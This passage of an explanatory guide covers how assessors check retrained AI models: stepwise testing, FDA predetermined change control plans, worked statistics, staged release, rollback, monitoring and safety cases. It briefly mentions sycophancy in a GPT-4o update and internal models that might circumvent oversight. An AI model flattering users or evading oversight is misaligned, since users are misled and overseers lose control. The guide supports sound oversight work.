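A developer can add the changes in an update one at a time and test the model after each, which gives similar evidence about causes to repeating a finished retraining with one change left out. Suppose an update combines fresh data, a new reward, a longer training run and two smaller changes. The developer trains with the fresh data alone and tests the result, then adds the new reward and tests again, and so on. Five changes take five training runs, while testing every combination would take 32. If a fault appears at the third step, the developer knows which addition made it appear and has a version from just before it.

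The third ingredient may cause the fault only in combination with something from the earlier steps. A small shift between two steps may also be indistinguishable from noise. And the method only detects problems that somebody measures. Without a test for sycophancy, every version of GPT-4o would have looked fine even if OpenAI had added the changes one at a time.

### Models people can read

For some tasks, the developer can use a model simple enough for a person to read, such as a list of points. Suppose the retailer's ranking tool adds up points for each applicant, and training sets the values:

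| Criterion | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant certificate | +3 | +3 |
| Each year of experience, up to five | +1 | +1 |
| Gap in employment of over six months | −1 | −4 |

The assessor can see exactly what changed in a few seconds, which no method for neural networks can guarantee. She still has to find out why the value fell to −4 and how many applicants the change pushes below the cut-off.

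How much worse a readable model performs depends on the task. The gap is often small when the input is a table with a few dozen meaningful columns, and usually large for photographs or free text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing. The developer can measure the gap by training both kinds of model on the same data. If the readable model is 1.5 percentage points less accurate, it makes 150 more mistakes in every 10,000 cases, and somebody has to decide whether being able to read the changes is worth that.

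Readable models have problems of their own. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a little new data can change the first question and rearrange everything below it, even when most decisions stay the same. If two criteria nearly always occur together, retraining can move points from one to the other with hardly any effect on the results. A tree with 5,000 branches is also too large to read in practice.

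### The American plan for changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme for settling much of this before a retraining happens. It reviews a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, whereas manufacturers expect devices that use AI to change. Since December 2022, American law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one. (The EU's exception for changes determined in advance is similar, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be.)

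FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. It also states how often updates will come, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device gets the same one.
- **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release. It fixes the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model.
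- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

The protocol also has to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against a slow decline over many updates.

FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific, testable changes. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind to improve performance, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. A plan can't cover a new intended use or most changes to the conditions or patients the device is for. Devices that update themselves can have a plan, but FDA suggests fixed boundaries for the updates. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, for instance by releasing a version that missed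 its pass mark, the device will generally be illegal to sell.

The boundary can be a fine one, as examples from FDA and from RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by a society for regulatory professionals, illustrate:

| Change | Covered by the plan? | Example from |
|---|---|---|
| A patient monitor, retrained as planned, gives fewer false alarms | Yes | FDA |
| The retrained monitor can also predict a crisis before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this | No, the plan had no method for testing predictions | FDA |
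| A hospital retrains a sepsis predictor with two extra blood values that the maker has already validated | Yes | RAPS |
| A laboratory retrains a general test reader to specialise in the COVID-19 virus | No, the narrower claim demands better performance | RAPS |

FDA issued the latest edition of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, though the law behind it is. A law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), describes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes the same three parts in the new edition and stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for a device to learn by itself or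 for its maker to replace the model at will.

### A permitted retraining, worked through

FDA's patient monitor example uses letters instead of values, so the numbers here are invented. The original version detects 900 of 1,000 recorded crises. The plan allows a retrained version if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and its detection rate is at most 3 percentage points lower.

The retrained version misses 25 crises that the original caught and catches 20 that it missed, for a total of 895. It has lost half a point. The uncertainty comes from the 45 cases that flipped, and the standard error is about √45 / 1,000, or 0.67 points. The worst plausible loss, at 95 per cent confidence, is

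−0.5 − 1.645 × 0.67 ≈ −1.6 points

which is within the limit of 3. False alarms on the same recordings of stable patients fall from 800 to 600, far more than chance would explain. The manufacturer can release the new version, update the labelling, tell the hospitals and file the results, all without a new application.

Now suppose the retrained version misses 60 crises that the original caught and still catches only 20 that the original missed. The loss is 4 points, and the worst plausible loss is about 5.5, so the version fails. Under FDA's recommendations, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version, and the hospitals keep using the old one. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. An assessor should ask how often the manufacturer has used that exception, because a version that is tested often enough will eventually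 pass by luck.

This procedure tests whether the change matters for two measured quantities, but not for anything without a pass mark. In FDA's example, the manufacturer simply noticed that the monitor had learned to predict crises. A harmful side effect could arise in the same way, and the plan does not guarantee that anyone would notice it.

### A real update under a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. The new version combines the original network with another that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. To pass, it had to detect the disease in more than 30 per cent of patients who had it and rule it out in more than 80 per cent of those who didn't. Neither rate could be more than 10 percentage points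 below the old version's.

On 300 patients, the detection rate rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent, and the share of other patients correctly cleared rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. The published figures imply that the result changed for ten patients, from wrong to right in eight and from right to wrong in two. The paper reports a McNemar p-value of 1.00, which seems to come from testing whether the two versions diagnose the disease equally often (each did so in 63 patients). Testing whether they are equally accurate, by comparing the eight corrections with the two new errors, gives a p-value of about 0.11. The update therefore looks harmless, but these results don't show that it improved accuracy.

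The pass mark was loose, because with a margin of 10 points, a version that detected only 32 per cent of cases instead of 41 could pass in a large enough trial. The test also reused the 300 patients from the original validation study, and at least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, the product's maker. The old model served as a fallback for the 29 patients who had no measurement of lung capacity, but the fallback only covers missing information, not an update that turns out to be faulty.

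Few manufacturers use these plans. Of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4 per cent) had one, according to a research letter described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Only 72 per cent of the 43 reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts and a plan for notifying users. The researchers worked from FDA databases, so some elements may be missing only from the public record. They call the low use a missed opportunity but couldn't identify what holds manufacturers back. Some may not intend to retrain.

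### Release in stages and the way back

Before anyone relies on a new version, the developer can run it alongside the old one on real cases and act only on the old one's answers. This repeats the paired comparison with inputs that are certain to be representative. It can't show how people respond to the new answers, which may be the main question for a chatbot.

The next step is to give the new version to a small share of users. If a service receives a million queries a day and sends 1 per cent of them to the new version, a fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 queries will occur there about once a day. After three days, there is a 95 per cent chance that it has occurred at least once, and about three people will have encountered it, compared with about 300 after a full release. Each stage has to last long enough for somebody to recognise the fault as well as encounter it.

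Rollback means returning to an earlier version. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider criteria for it in advance, and RAPS describes devices that keep learning but let the user go back to an earlier state or the factory setting. A rollback limits further harm even if nobody understands the fault. But it doesn't reopen decisions the faulty version has already made, and in a system that learns during use, it also discards anything the system has learned correctly since the earlier version.

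### What monitoring finds too late

Most monitoring compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes, so it can't detect an error until the outcome is known. Zillow, an American property company, used a model to price the houses it bought, and the model didn't adjust to a changing market. Brecker and colleagues report that the company detected the problem late, lost $304 million and closed the service in November 2021. A company can be certain that it mispriced a house only when it resells it. The retailer may never be certain that its ranking tool made a mistake, because it doesn't find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

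Monitoring a model's inputs for drift gives an earlier warning. FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses plans for detecting such drift after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. But if retraining caused the fault, the inputs may look unchanged.

Researchers on certification have therefore called for continuous assessment, in which an assessor keeps checking a system after certifying it. In an audit-based version, the developer's staff collect the logs, test results and training records for every update, and the assessor inspects them at short intervals. She can then confirm that the controls operated and that each version stayed within its limits. Because she depends on the developer's evidence, she should rerun a random sample of the tests and keep some test cases secret. Brecker and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment is possible only to a limited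 extent.

### A safety case before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea from deploying a system to developing it, including training and fine-tuning. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases come before further frontier training runs.

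That would be earlier than models are usually assessed. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. A case written before training can't cite the new model's behaviour, so it has to rest on the data, the rewards, the security around the run, the tests planned for each checkpoint and the results that would stop the training. It gives the assessor a dated statement of what the developer intended, which makes it easier to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones later.

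### An order of work for the assessor

1. **Fix the requirement.** Write down the limit the system must meet, the budget, and whether the client needs to know the cause of any change or only whether it matters.
2. **Demand the materials.** Ask for both models with their instructions and filters, the training records, the developer's list of intended changes, and the results of failed attempts as well as the successful one. Note every refusal.
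3. **Check the materials.** Confirm that the new model is the one in use and that the old one reproduces its saved outputs. Replay some of the training if the developer allows it.
4. **Compare behaviour first.** Run both models on representative cases, list the flips and sort them by group. If the new model breaks the limit, stop and report that. Finding the cause is then the developer's job, unless the client has asked for it.
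5. **Run the cheap comparisons.** Take a vote on the logits with several kinds of text and have a language model describe the differences between paired answers. Run the same methods on two batches from the old model as a control.
6. **Test each suspicion** on fresh cases, with both models.
7. **Look inside only if the stakes justify it.** Train crosscoders with several seeds, and plant known changes in copies of the update to measure how many the search finds.
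8. **Stop** when no likely result would alter the decision. If the budget runs out earlier, report the search as incomplete, not as clean.

The finding should state the access, the methods, their power to detect a change and what nobody examined. For the hospital's classifier, it might read:

> We had the weights of both versions and the training records, but the developer did not let us rerun any training. On 10,000 representative scans, accuracy did not fall by more than the agreed 2 points for any age group or machine. A fault affecting fewer than about 3 in 10,000 scans could have escaped this test. We also searched the update for internal changes, using a method that found six of ten changes we had planted in copies of it (the plausible detection rate for such changes is 26 to 88 per cent). We did not examine scans of children, and we cannot rule out deliberate tampering. This finding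 applies only to the version whose checksum appears below, and it lapses when the model is next retrained.
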